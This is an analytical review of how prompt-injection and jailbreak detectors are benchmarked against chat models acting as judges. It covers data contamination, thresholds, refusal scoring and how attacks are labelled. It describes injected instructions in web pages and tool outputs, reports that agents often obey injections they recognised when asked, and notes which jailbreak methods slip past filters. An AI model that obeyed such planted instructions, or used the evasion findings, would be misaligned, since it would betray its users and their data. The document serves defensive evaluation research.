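On the agent data, the judges caught 54% to 78% of the injections, and the best filter, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% and 100%. One specialized filter clearly beat the judges, but the judges were weak. Both are small models from 2024, Liu compressed them further to save memory, and each had only one prompt. The Llama judge's result on AgentDojo is also very uncertain (95% interval: 27% to 75%) because a few benign outputs with high scores determine its threshold.

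### What the training data explains

The makers of two of the filters publish enough about their training data for an audit. Liu searched that data for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and every clean BIPIA text, and for attacks from the agent benchmarks.

PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data, but none from the test half. The 95.1% in the table comes from the test half alone, so PIGuard was not trained on those attacks. But its training data did include the same kinds of emails and tables, with attacks inserted in the same ways, and 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. Adding the training-half attacks to the test raises PIGuard's detection rate only to 97.9%.

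A second comparison tests whether training on an attack's words helps a filter catch the attack when the surrounding text is different. Liu took the attacks planted in τ-bench from another public collection, InjecAgent. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts, never inside a tool's output. In τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those carrying one of the other attacks, so training on the words gave it no visible advantage.

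Liu concludes that a filter works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs. Horizon-Labs fits this account. Its makers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and the audit found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources it checked. But the account is based on two filters, only nine InjecAgent attacks were new to PIGuard, and the audit's search for exact copies would miss paraphrases. Wolf Defender's makers report testing it on data derived from AgentDojo and don't publish its training data, so its 73.8% there is hard to interpret.

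Familiar inputs mostly help specialized filters, because their makers train them on labeled collections of attacks that benchmark makers often use too. Unfamiliar inputs can favor general models. PIGuard's 2.1% on AgentDojo is little evidence of how well a filter of the same size could do after training on tool outputs, so a benchmark that included only older filters would make general models look too strong by comparison. It is unclear whether PIGuard's lead on BELLS-O's injection test depends on familiar data, because Liu's audit did not cover the two collections in that test.

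### Learning the source instead of the attack

A classifier can also score well without recognizing attacks if it can tell which dataset an input came from. Fomin (2026) examined this in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign text, including one made up of emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier can label that whole dataset correctly by learning that anything resembling an Enron email is benign.

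Fomin trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the internal activity of an open chat model while it processes a prompt. The chat model gives no verdict of its own, so a probe is closer to a specialized filter than to a judge. In the usual test, called cross-validation, the evaluator mixes all the datasets, divides the mixture into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every test prompt then has neighbors from its own dataset in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes them:

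1. Set aside one whole dataset, such as the Enron emails.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Score every prompt in the dataset that was left out.
4. Repeat until each dataset has been left out once.
5. Pool the scores and calculate one overall result.

The overall measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 when each test dataset was new to the probe, so the chance of ranking a benign input above an attack rose from about 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other chat models, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

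The results behind the average differed greatly between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one collection of jailbreaks and injections, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. The results also depended on the underlying chat model. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks without having trained on them, while one on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

The probes could have learned to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 6%. But removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. There is also still a gap of 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets that mix attacks with benign prompts, where the source alone doesn't reveal whether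 a prompt is an attack. Some of the loss must come from new kinds of attacks. Part of the fall in AUC may also be an artifact of pooling, since a different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

A smaller experiment shows how much a classifier's score can depend on whether the test resembles its training data. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained an encoder classifier on synthetic prompts built from templates. It classified every prompt correctly in a random tenth of the training pool held out for testing, but 70.1% of those prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Akhi then tested the same kind of classifier mainly on encoded attacks and attacks split into pieces, neither of which was in its training data, and accuracy was 75.5%. Adding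 24 examples of these attacks to the training data raised the score on a related part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%. A developer can therefore fill a gap like this with few examples, but has to know about it first.

Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets favors a filter trained on that data over a chat model acting as a judge, which gets no such training. In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues trained their detector on 29,500 pairs of web pages and tested it on another 9,175 pairs produced by the same process. Each pair contains an attacked page and a clean copy that differs only in the injection, so the page's topic or layout can't reveal the label. But the detector had already seen thousands of injections collected, selected and inserted in the same way as those in the test, while the general models had not.

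On HTML pages, the detector reached an F1 of 98.3, against 91.6 for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the prompted models. This is a reasonable forecast for a company that will use the detector on similar pages, such as Perplexity, where several of the researchers work, but it is probably too optimistic for anyone else. Attacks also change over time. Among the injections it dated to 2026, the team found 133 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal that had not appeared in 2025. Nearly all the injections have dates, so the detector could be tested on attacks newer than its training data, which would better predict next year's performance.

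### Have the general models seen the test?

General chat models may also have seen the test data, because they are trained on enormous amounts of web text that may include public benchmarks and their labels. Outsiders can rarely check, since most developers don't publish their training data. Any such exposure could give the chat models an advantage over the filters.

Liu used dates to rule out memorization. The training data of Llama-3.1-8B ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out, so its 55.3% on AgentDojo can't come from memory. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on a benchmark from 2024. One appearance of a benchmark among trillions of words of training data probably helps a model less than direct training on labeled BIPIA inputs helps PIGuard, but neither Liu nor Fomin measured the effect of such exposure on a current chat model.

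Evaluators can also write new prompts to avoid testing filters on ones they saw in training. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten specialized filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell by only 6.5 points. Young suggests that some filters had been trained on the public prompts.

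That may be true, but the two sets differ in more than age. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as academic research or company business. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts are benign, compared with more than a third of the public ones. A filter that lets most prompts through would therefore score much worse on the new set, even if it had been trained on neither.

BELLS-O provides a rough check on whether new requests alone are hard for filters. Its moderation test contains 680 harmful requests that Waibl and colleagues wrote or generated and 420 from older datasets. Qwen3Guard missed about 56 of the 1,100, so it caught at least 91% of the new requests even if every miss was among them (calculated from the published counts). Young's requests were also new, but most were disguised, while those in BELLS-O were plain, so the disguise looks like the bigger problem. Young tested no general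 chat models, so it is unclear whether their scores would have fallen as far.

### When a contestant writes or labels the test

In the first run of BELLS-O, the small general model Ministral 3B caught about 97% of the harmful content and won by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues found the result suspicious because they had used an uncensored version of another Mistral model to write part of the test. Language models leave statistical regularities in their text, sometimes called fingerprints, that a related model may respond to.

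The team had a model that was not part of the comparison paraphrase the 380 synthetic harmful requests, then ran the test again. Ministral 3B's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Only about a third of the harmful requests had been rewritten, so an overall drop of 3 points implies a drop of roughly 9 points on those requests (also calculated from the counts). In the current version, most systems score slightly higher on the synthetic requests than on the others, by a median of 2.8 points, and the Mistral models show no extra advantage.

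Bias is harder to rule out in the test of responses. The same Mistral-based model wrote all the responses, harmful and benign, so there is no human text for comparison. The team paraphrased these too, but Ministral 3B still has the highest detection rate. It also flags 6.9% of the benign responses, against 1.7% of the benign requests, none of which the generator wrote. Traces of the generator's style left after paraphrasing would produce this pattern, because a system that reacts to that style will also flag harmless text. Ordinary caution about long answers would produce the same pattern, and the published results can't separate the two explanations.

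If test data carries traces of the model that generated it, those traces favor related models, whether they are specialized filters or general chat models. Many specialized filters are fine-tuned versions of open chat models, so a test written by a Qwen model might help Qwen3Guard as easily as a general Qwen model.

Labels can also give a model an advantage. GPT-4 may have had one in the 2025 benchmark, which it won, because it was the first to label the data. Mariaccia and colleagues kept a separate evaluation set for GPT-4, but humans checked the benign labels less than the others. Any advantage would therefore most likely show in GPT-4's low false-positive rate of 1.5%.

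Any advantage GPT-4 gained from its part in the labeling would have to be large to affect the main conclusion. By the benchmark's formula, GPT-4 would tie with the runner-up, Grok 2, if its true false-positive rate were 7.5%, and with the best specialized product only if that rate were about 23%. The other five general models took no part in the labeling and still outranked every specialized product. The labeling may therefore have determined which general model came first, but it can't explain the general models' lead as a group.

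In BrowseSafe++, general models helped choose the attacks. Chen and colleagues started with pages that a classifier based on a language model had flagged in a working browser agent, plus a sample of pages that matched suspicious text patterns. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash then each voted twice on whether a page contained a real injection. The team kept only pages with at least four of the six votes, which were 5.3% of the total. An injection that such models consistently miss therefore had almost no chance of entering the test. This should raise the detection rates of general models, especially GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested.

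The selection helped the general models much less with false alarms. The team used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the finished pages and discarded pairs whose clean page did not pass as benign. Yet when Sonnet 5 was given the benchmark's detection prompt, it flagged 21% to 28% of the clean pages, depending on the format. GPT-5.5 flagged about 20%. BrowseSafe++ thus favors general models in its choice of attacks and its own detector in its split. The detector's large lead suggests that the second bias is stronger, or that the detector is better at this task.

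### Tests from companies with a stake

Commercial interests are another reason to examine these comparisons closely. Waibl and colleagues, none of whom sells filters, point out that the company Guardrails AI publishes an index of filters in which its own products lead most categories.

A milder case is Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which came out of a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA and includes several NVIDIA filters. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes the prompts it used. The 7,232 test prompts come from three public datasets that NVIDIA did not make. One of them, WildGuardTest, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, whose filter WildGuard is also in the comparison. WildGuardTest makes up a third of the headline score, so WildGuard's results on the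 other two datasets deserve more weight.

The prompts favor the specialized side more directly. Most filters ran with their makers' recommended templates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models got a full policy with definitions, exceptions and six worked examples. The general gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained further to make the safeguard models, got a short instruction to decide whether a guardrail should block the text. A difference in their results could come from the extra training or from the better instructions. Artificial Analysis rightly calls the gpt-oss results exploratory.

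### How the input reaches each system

A test can favor general models by letting them read more of each text than the filters. Liu followed the filters' model cards and let seven of the fifteen, including PIGuard, read only the first 512 tokens of a text, or about 400 words. The judges read up to 6,000 characters, or about 1,000 words, so they could see an injection near the end of a long text when those seven filters could not. Customers who run the filters the same way would face the same weakness, but they can avoid it by scanning the text in pieces, as Liu did for Prompt Guard and Sheltron. The remaining four filters, among them Horizon-Labs, read up to 2,048 tokens and did not have this disadvantage.

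BrowseSafe++ gave the detector a better setup than the general models. The detector read each page in overlapping windows and kept the highest score. Chen and colleagues also used part of the training data to set a separate threshold for each page format. The general models all received the same prompt, written for HTML, even when the page was plain Markdown or a screenshot. However, the paper's usual scoring rule helped some general models by excluding pages they refused to classify. Claude Fable 5.1 gets an F1 of 90.4 on HTML under that rule, and 86.6 when every refusal counts as a flag.

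Some filters also need the source of a text as input. Sheltron accepts a marker for the source, and Liu tested it on the benign outputs from τ-bench. Sheltron flagged 85.6% of them when the source was given as "other" and 4.4% when it was given as a tool result. An evaluator who overlooked the marker could conclude from the first result that the filter is useless.

Markup can have a similar effect. A banking tool in AgentDojo returns a short record whose only content is that the password was updated, and PIGuard gives it a score of 1.00, the highest possible. False alarms like this one would stop more than half of AgentDojo's tasks. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. On software documentation, stripping the formatting lowered the false-positive rate from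 24.6% to 5.6%.

These effects are large at a filter's default threshold, but they mostly shift all of its scores up or down together. When Liu set each system's threshold to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the AgentDojo injections without the field names. Sheltron caught 95.2% of the τ-bench injections with the right marker and 92.3% with the generic one, and it did better with the generic marker on AgentDojo. Careless formatting can therefore harm a filter's published false-positive rate much more than its ability to tell attacks from benign text.

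An evaluator may also exclude a filter from a test entirely. Fomin left Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard out of the InjecAgent test because they can't accept descriptions of an agent's tools, but gave the judge the same information rewritten as ordinary text. Liu gave Prompt Guard 2 only the tool's output, with no description of the tool. The larger version caught 57.9% of the InjecAgent attacks planted in τ-bench, slightly more than the Qwen judge.

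## Recognizing, refusing and not obeying an attack

Suppose four systems receive the recipe page with the planted line about ending the summary with "pineapple". A specialized filter returns a score of 0.97. A chat model acting as a judge replies "1", meaning that the page contains an attack. Another chat model, asked to summarize the page, declines. A third summarizes the recipe without adding "pineapple" at the end. An evaluator could count all four results as successes, but only the filter and the judge classified the page. The model that declined may have done so for another reason, and the one that summarized the recipe may not have recognized the line as an attack.

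These results need different amounts of interpretation before they become verdicts. Software compares the filter's score with a threshold, but it has to find a label in the judge's reply. Waibl and colleagues accepted a label only if the reply began with it, while Chen and colleagues had nearly all their models fill in a form with a 0 or a 1 and an explanation. Software identifies a refusal by looking for typical phrases or a code from the model's provider. To show that an attack did not influence an answer, someone has to know what the attacker wanted and look for traces of it.

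### The same page with and without an attack

BrowseSafe++, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, tests recognition and behavior on the same 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair differ only in the injection. Most of the injections come from live websites. The team kept the wording of these injections and had a model rewrite the rest of each page to remove personal information. Each pair includes a user's task, the expected answer and the attacker's goal.

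In the detection test, each general model received one page and a policy describing prompt injection, but not the user's task. The policy told the model to prefer "safe" for legitimate content unless malicious intent was clear, but several of the strongest models still flagged many clean pages. The table gives results for HTML. The detection rates are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

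| System | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 98% | 1.35% | 98.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% | 91.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 20.99% | 89.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.32% | 88.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.03% | 86.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.41% | 19.76 |

The F1 scores of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 differ by less than two points, although one flags a quarter of the clean pages and the other misses a fifth of the attacks. The trained detector has the lowest false-positive rate in the table and misses only about 2% of the attacks, partly because its training pages closely resemble the test pages.

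Whether a model recognizes an injection also depends on the format in which it receives the page. Chen and colleagues converted every HTML page to Markdown, a screenshot and an accessibility tree, the structured outline that browsers provide for screen readers. They checked that the injection survived each conversion. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B detected 73.7% of the attacks in its best text format and 87.7% in at least one of the three text formats. Of the attacks it detected at all, it flagged 18.5% in only one format. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 fell from 78 in its best text format to 38 on screenshots. So a model that recognizes an attack in a page's HTML may miss it in a screenshot of the same page.

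### Flagging an injection and following it

Fifteen of the general models then worked as agents on the attacked pages. Chen and colleagues compared what each agent did with the same model's verdict on the Markdown version of the page. They found 11,035 cases in which a model followed an injection, and in 8,182 of those cases the model had flagged the page in the separate detection test:

P(flagged | followed) = 8,182 / 11,035 = 74.15%

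Of the injections that the model followed, it had flagged three quarters. This share, P(flagged | followed), is easy to confuse with P(followed | flagged), the share of flagged injections that the model followed, which is far lower.

The results for Sonnet 5 show how far apart the two can be. It both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of the pages with valid results in both tests. That is a share of all those pages, so it is neither of the two conditional probabilities. On Markdown, Sonnet 5 flagged about 98% of the attacked pages, so it followed roughly 20% of the injections it flagged. And because it missed only about 2% of the pages, at least 91% of the injections it followed must be ones it had flagged. (These are calculations from the published rates, and they assume that the pages with valid results resemble the others.)

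The pooled figure of 74.15% should be compared with the average share of all attacked Markdown pages that the fifteen models flagged, which was about 78%, again calculated from the published scores. If flagging and following were unrelated, the pooled figure would be expected to be roughly the same. The 74% is therefore weak evidence that recognizing an attack in one test makes a model much less likely to follow it in another, and no evidence that recognizing it makes the model more likely to do so.

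Even this comparison is rough, because the models differ so much. Llama 3.1 8B failed to flag the injection and followed it on 18.95% of its pages, which could account for up to 1,739 of the 2,853 injections that the models followed without flagging. Excluding Llama 3.1 8B could raise the pooled figure to about 88%.

The flag and the action came from separate calls to the model. In the detection test, the model had a security policy and a single question to answer. As an agent, it had tools for opening pages, sending email, submitting forms and saving notes, and its instructions were to complete the user's request without pausing for confirmation. Nobody asked the agent whether the page contained an injection. The experiment shows that a model can identify an attack when asked about it and still obey it when working as an agent, but not that Sonnet 5 noticed an attack in the middle of a task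 and went along with it.

A flag on an attacked page doesn't prove that the model found the injection. Sonnet 5 flagged 21% of the clean Markdown pages, so it would probably have flagged some of the attacked pages even without the injection.

If the agents had first screened their pages with the detection prompt and stopped whenever it flagged one, they would have avoided 74% of the injections they followed. Sonnet 5 would have avoided at least 91%, but it would also have blocked about a fifth of the harmless pages.

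Mariaccia and colleagues suggested this kind of self-check in 2025, after finding a similar gap with harmful requests. They had each model judge whether requests were harmful, and also sent it the same requests as ordinary messages. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had classified as harmful, and that Mistral Large answered more than half. They call this a lack of "metacognitive coherence".

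The exact percentages are hard to interpret. According to the chart's caption, they include mismatches in both directions, so they also cover requests that a model classified as benign and then refused. Such refusals are annoying, but they aren't failures to act on recognized harm. Answering a harmful request can also be right, depending on the answer. A model might classify a question about secretly tracking someone as harmful and reply that doing so is illegal, and the paper gives no rule for scoring such a reply. The basic finding is still plausible, and it is a good reason not to predict how a model will behave as an assistant from its score as a judge.

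### What counts as following

The 19.74% for Sonnet 5 depends on a broad definition of following an injection. Chen and colleagues told the judge, GPT-5.4, to count any movement toward the injected instruction, even if partial or unsuccessful. An attempt to email the attacker's address counted, although the tools in this test only simulated their actions. So did a statement that the agent would carry out the injected instruction, or a tone, format or topic that came only from the injection. An agent that finished the user's task correctly but adopted a persona from the page was also counted as following the injection.

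In another experiment, the team used a much stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if it met the attacker's whole goal. They ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks sampled from the benchmark and fixed the conditions for success before each test. A program they call a goal verifier then checked the agent's final answer, the state of its files, messages and settings, or both. For Sonnet 5, the original injections succeeded on 21 of the 1,024 tasks (2.05%).

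The stricter standard probably explains much of the difference between 19.74% and 2.05%, but the appendix shows that other things changed too:

- The first figure is a share of the attacked test pages with valid results in both tests, and the second is a share of the smaller sample of tasks.
- The first group of agents had simulated tools, while the second group could really change things inside a sandbox, a closed test environment.
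- The first group had orders to carry out every step without asking for confirmation. The instructions for the second group were milder and told the agents to treat retrieved content as external information.

For the first group, GPT-5.4 also judged whether the agent had fully achieved the attacker's goal. Those judgments would show how much of the difference comes from the definition alone, but the paper reports only the looser measure.

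The choice of measure can change which agent looks safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged and followed only 2.90% of the injections, far fewer than Sonnet 5. But in the test with the goal verifier, the original injections succeeded on 2.93% of tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, slightly more often than for Sonnet 5. That difference, 30 successes against 21, could be chance, though Sonnet 5 was also much harder to attack after the team revised the injections. Perhaps Sonnet 5 often starts following an injected instruction but doesn't complete it. If so, a company worried about strange output would prefer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one worried about stolen data might prefer Sonnet 5.

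An agent can finish the user's task and still obey an attack. In a test with revised injections, 194 attacks made an agent change something in the sandbox, and the agent also completed the user's task in 182 of those cases.

Detection rates are a poor guide to how many attacks a detector prevents, for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues put their trained detector in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections. Successful attacks fell from 41 to 14 of the 1,024 tasks (counts calculated from the published rates). If the detector's misses had been a random sample of the attacks, only about two would have succeeded. The injections it missed may have been unusually effective. The team also found attacks that succeeded despite a block because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page can do.

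### How to score a refusal

Some models refuse to judge a page instead of answering "yes" or "no". In the detection test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 25% to 30% of the pages, depending on the format. On HTML, it refused 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. The table adds a third scoring rule to the two that Chen and colleagues used. This rule counts a refusal as letting the page through. The last row and all the detection rates are calculated from the published figures.

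| Treatment of refusals on HTML | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the page out | 90% | 6.53% | 90.4 |
| Count as a flag | 94% | 23.57% | 86.6 |
| Count as no flag | 52% | 5.3% | 66.3 |

The two published false-positive rates, roughly 6.5% and 23.5%, come from the same replies. Of every 100 clean pages, Fable 5.1 refused about 18 and flagged about 5 of the 82 it answered. The lower rate is the share of answered pages that it flagged, and the higher rate is the share of all pages that it either flagged or refused.

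The second row describes what users will experience if the software around the judge blocks a page when no verdict comes back, and the third row describes what they will experience if it passes the page on to the agent. The first row shows how accurate the model is when it gives a verdict, which is useful to know, but a working product has to block or pass every page.

The other difficulty is that "refusal" covers several events with different causes:

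- **The model applies a policy.** It treats the text as forbidden content and writes a refusal instead of a label. Waibl and colleagues exclude such replies from their rates. Chen and colleagues also exclude refusals, except in the second scoring of Fable 5.1.
- **The provider blocks the request.** A separate classifier stops it before or during the reply. Waibl and colleagues count this as a "harmful" verdict. Chen and colleagues don't separate such blocks from other refusals.
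- **The model is merely cautious.** It declines to handle a text that looks risky, without having decided whether it is an attack. From outside, this usually looks the same as applying a policy, and both benchmarks treat it the same way.
- **There is no usable verdict.** The text is too long, the connection fails, or the reply contains no label. Both benchmarks exclude these cases, Chen and colleagues after up to three more attempts for most models.

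In a test of refusals, any of the first three could count in the model's favor, because the attacker got no answer. In the agent comparison, Chen and colleagues excluded agents' refusals to do the user's task. An agent that refuses the task has resisted the injection, but it also hasn't done what the user asked.

These rules can change published results substantially. Waibl and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their jailbreak test. Excluding the requests that Anthropic's classifiers stopped lowers the rate to 3.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same exclusion lowers it from 25.6% to 14.2%. Most of Sonnet 4.6's apparent false alarms therefore came from the classifiers rather than the model acting as judge. Counting the stopped requests still makes sense for customers, because they get the classifiers along with the model and receive no usable reply when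 a request is stopped.

Blocks can also raise a detection rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 97% of the harmful requests in the child endangerment category, but in a typical run Google's safeguards blocked about 42 of the category's 100 requests, so the model never gave a verdict on them.

Excluding replies without a verdict tends to help models that often fail to give one. GPT-OSS 20B gave a verdict on only 13,960 of the 19,049 jailbreak prompts, and it appeared to raise fewer false alarms than the larger gpt-oss-120b. That advantage disappeared when Waibl and colleagues counted written refusals as blocks. The five specialized filters in the same test gave a verdict on every prompt, so exclusions could not help them. The problem was more extreme in a 2025 comparison by Mariaccia and colleagues. The Llama chat models failed to answer the yes-or-no question more than half the time, and the team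 dropped them. The ranking therefore included only general models that could do the task.

### Why a failed jailbreak is still an attack

JailbreakBench and HarmBench test the target, which is the model an attacker wants to exploit. If the target refuses, the attack has failed. An evaluator can reuse the prompts to test a filter, but each prompt then needs its own label.

It is a mistake to label failed jailbreaks benign. 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for jailbreaks and develops a filter called SusFactor, rejects this labeling because a failed jailbreak still contains harmful content that a filter should flag. Suppose a test set contains 100 jailbreaks, 60 of which worked against the target, and 100 ordinary questions. A perfect filter flags all 100 jailbreaks and none of the questions. If the evaluator labels the 40 failed jailbreaks benign, the perfect filter gets a false-positive rate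 of 40 out of 140, or 29%. A more robust target would raise that rate, because more of the jailbreaks would fail and be labeled benign.

0DIN therefore used 338 successful jailbreaks from JailbreakBench as attacks, along with 100 benign prompts. This fixes the labels, but each attack was included because it worked on a particular target. If that target or a closely related model is also tested as a judge, the attacks have already got past its defenses or those of its relative. It may still recognize a prompt as an attack, even if it would have answered it.

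The mix of attack methods also affects the measured miss rate. In 0DIN's test, Prompt Guard 2 missed about 80% of the attacks from PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps rewording the request in natural language. It missed only 2% of those from DSN, which leaves recognizable traces in the text. Its overall miss rate of 23.7% is an average across these two methods and one other, and would be much higher on a set with more PAIR attacks. SusFactor missed about 12% of each kind, which is a better result for a filter meant to catch all jailbreaks. However, 0DIN built SusFactor, and the filter flagged 9% of the benign prompts, compared with 4% for Prompt Guard 2.

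0DIN calls the share of attacks that a filter misses the "attack success rate", which could mislead a reader who compares papers. No protected model replied to any prompt in 0DIN's test, so its figure can't be compared with the 2.05% for Sonnet 5, which measures completed attacks.

Waibl and colleagues left out prompts that an automated search had tuned to a target and instead applied common patterns from such attacks to their own requests. We can therefore learn little from their test about an attacker who runs such a search against a real product, including its filter.

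### Filters inside chat models and chat models inside filters

The blocks that raised Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate reflect a larger problem with comparing specialized filters and chat models. A company that sends text to a hosted chat model often gets the combination of that model and its provider's filters. The best-known example of such filters is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language, uses language models to generate training examples from them, and trains classifiers on those examples to check its chat models' inputs and outputs. Outsiders can't obtain the classifiers separately, so neither Mariaccia and colleagues nor Waibl and colleagues could test them as filters.

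A provider's safeguards may also change which model replies. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests for Fable 5 to a weaker model. An evaluator who records only the requested model's name could attribute the weaker model's verdict to Fable 5. Suspicious requests are the most likely to trigger such safeguards, and they make up most of an attack-detection benchmark.

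Constitutional classifiers can also count as evidence for either side. Mariaccia and colleagues describe them as general language models trained to act as filters, and regard them as support for the view that general capabilities matter most. But a model trained only to label text is a specialized filter by the definition used here, so a strong result for constitutional classifiers would be a success for specialization. The disagreement is about whether "general" refers to the source of the classifier's knowledge, which is broad training on ordinary text, or to its task, which is narrow.

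Many filters that anyone can download are also built on general models. NVIDIA built one of the filters in BELLS-O on Llama 3.1, and PolyGuard has versions based on Qwen and Ministral. Chen and colleagues started their detector from a small general model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and replaced the part that generates text with one that produces a score. When such a filter beats a chat model, the result can't show that broad training is unnecessary, because the filter has had broad training too.

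Comparing a filter with the chat model it came from shows more clearly what the extra training adds. Waibl and colleagues tested one such pair on their 1,400 moderation requests. GPT-OSS 20B gave a verdict on an average of 1,124 requests per run and caught 61.9% of the harmful ones among them. The filter that OpenAI made from it, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, gave a verdict on 1,391 and caught 89.0%. Neither flagged more than 0.2% of the benign requests. The extra training seems to have improved both the model's judgments and its ability to give them in the required form, but the two systems also had different instructions, which may explain part of the gain. The larger chat model gpt-oss-120b, without that extra training, caught 93.5%.

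## Thresholds and matched false-positive rates

A filter gives each input a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which an input is flagged as an attack. Suppose a filter gives three attacks scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four benign inputs scores of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.8, it catches one attack and flags no benign inputs. At 0.5, it catches two attacks and flags one benign input. At 0.25, it catches all three attacks and still flags only one benign input. Depending on the threshold, its maker could accurately report a detection rate of 33%, 67% or 100%.

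The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it (AUROC, which Fomin called AUC) is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input.

The example has 12 pairs of an attack and a benign input. The attack has the higher score in 10 of them, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. (A tie counts as half.) Only the order of the scores matters, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing systems with different scales. But a working filter has to use one threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how well the filter does at that threshold.

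### Curves that cross

Two hypothetical systems show the problem.

| False-positive rate | Filter detects | Judge detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 65% | 70% |
| 20% | 72% | 95% |

If these points are joined by straight lines, the judge has an AUROC of 0.93 and the filter has 0.82. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter catches twice as many attacks as the judge. The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 4.4%, so the better choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

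AUROC favors the judge here because it weights all false-positive rates equally. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the full range, so a system that detected no attacks at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99. Security researchers therefore often report the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, usually 1%.

Curves measured on real detectors also cross. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks in *Beyond AUROC*. One detector, MTK, reads the protected model's internal activity. Another measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text looks to a language model. With Llama-2 as the protected model, MTK's average AUROC was 0.935 and the perplexity detector's was 0.574, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, MTK caught 57.0% of the attacks and the perplexity detector caught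 25.2%. With thresholds set for 1%, the perplexity detector caught more, 17.1% compared with 12.5% for MTK. The perplexity detector easily catches attacks that end in a string of odd characters but misses most fluent ones, so allowing more false alarms helps it catch few additional attacks.

In the same experiment, MTK caught 11.4% of one attack family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. When detection rises this steeply, roughly equal false-positive rates may not be close enough for a fair comparison between two systems.

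*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) reports a similar reversal on a test with 384 benign prompts. An elaborate combination of classifiers had a higher AUROC than a simple classifier based on word counts (0.78 versus 0.67), but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught none of the attacks, while the simple classifier caught 11%.

### Why judges are hard to match

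Matching false-positive rates is easy for an encoder such as Prompt Guard, because the operator can move the threshold until the filter flags the desired share of benign inputs. A judge that replies only "0" or "1" has a single operating point for each prompt. The evaluator can change it only by rewording the prompt, and the effect is hard to predict. An assistant that answers or refuses also has no adjustable threshold, so the evaluator has to accept whatever shares of attacks and benign requests it refuses.

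Fomin measured how much the wording of a judge's instructions can change its classifications. Llama-3.1-8B classified 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and benign text, using four different instructions.

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify the text | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| The same, naming indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
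| With three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| In the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

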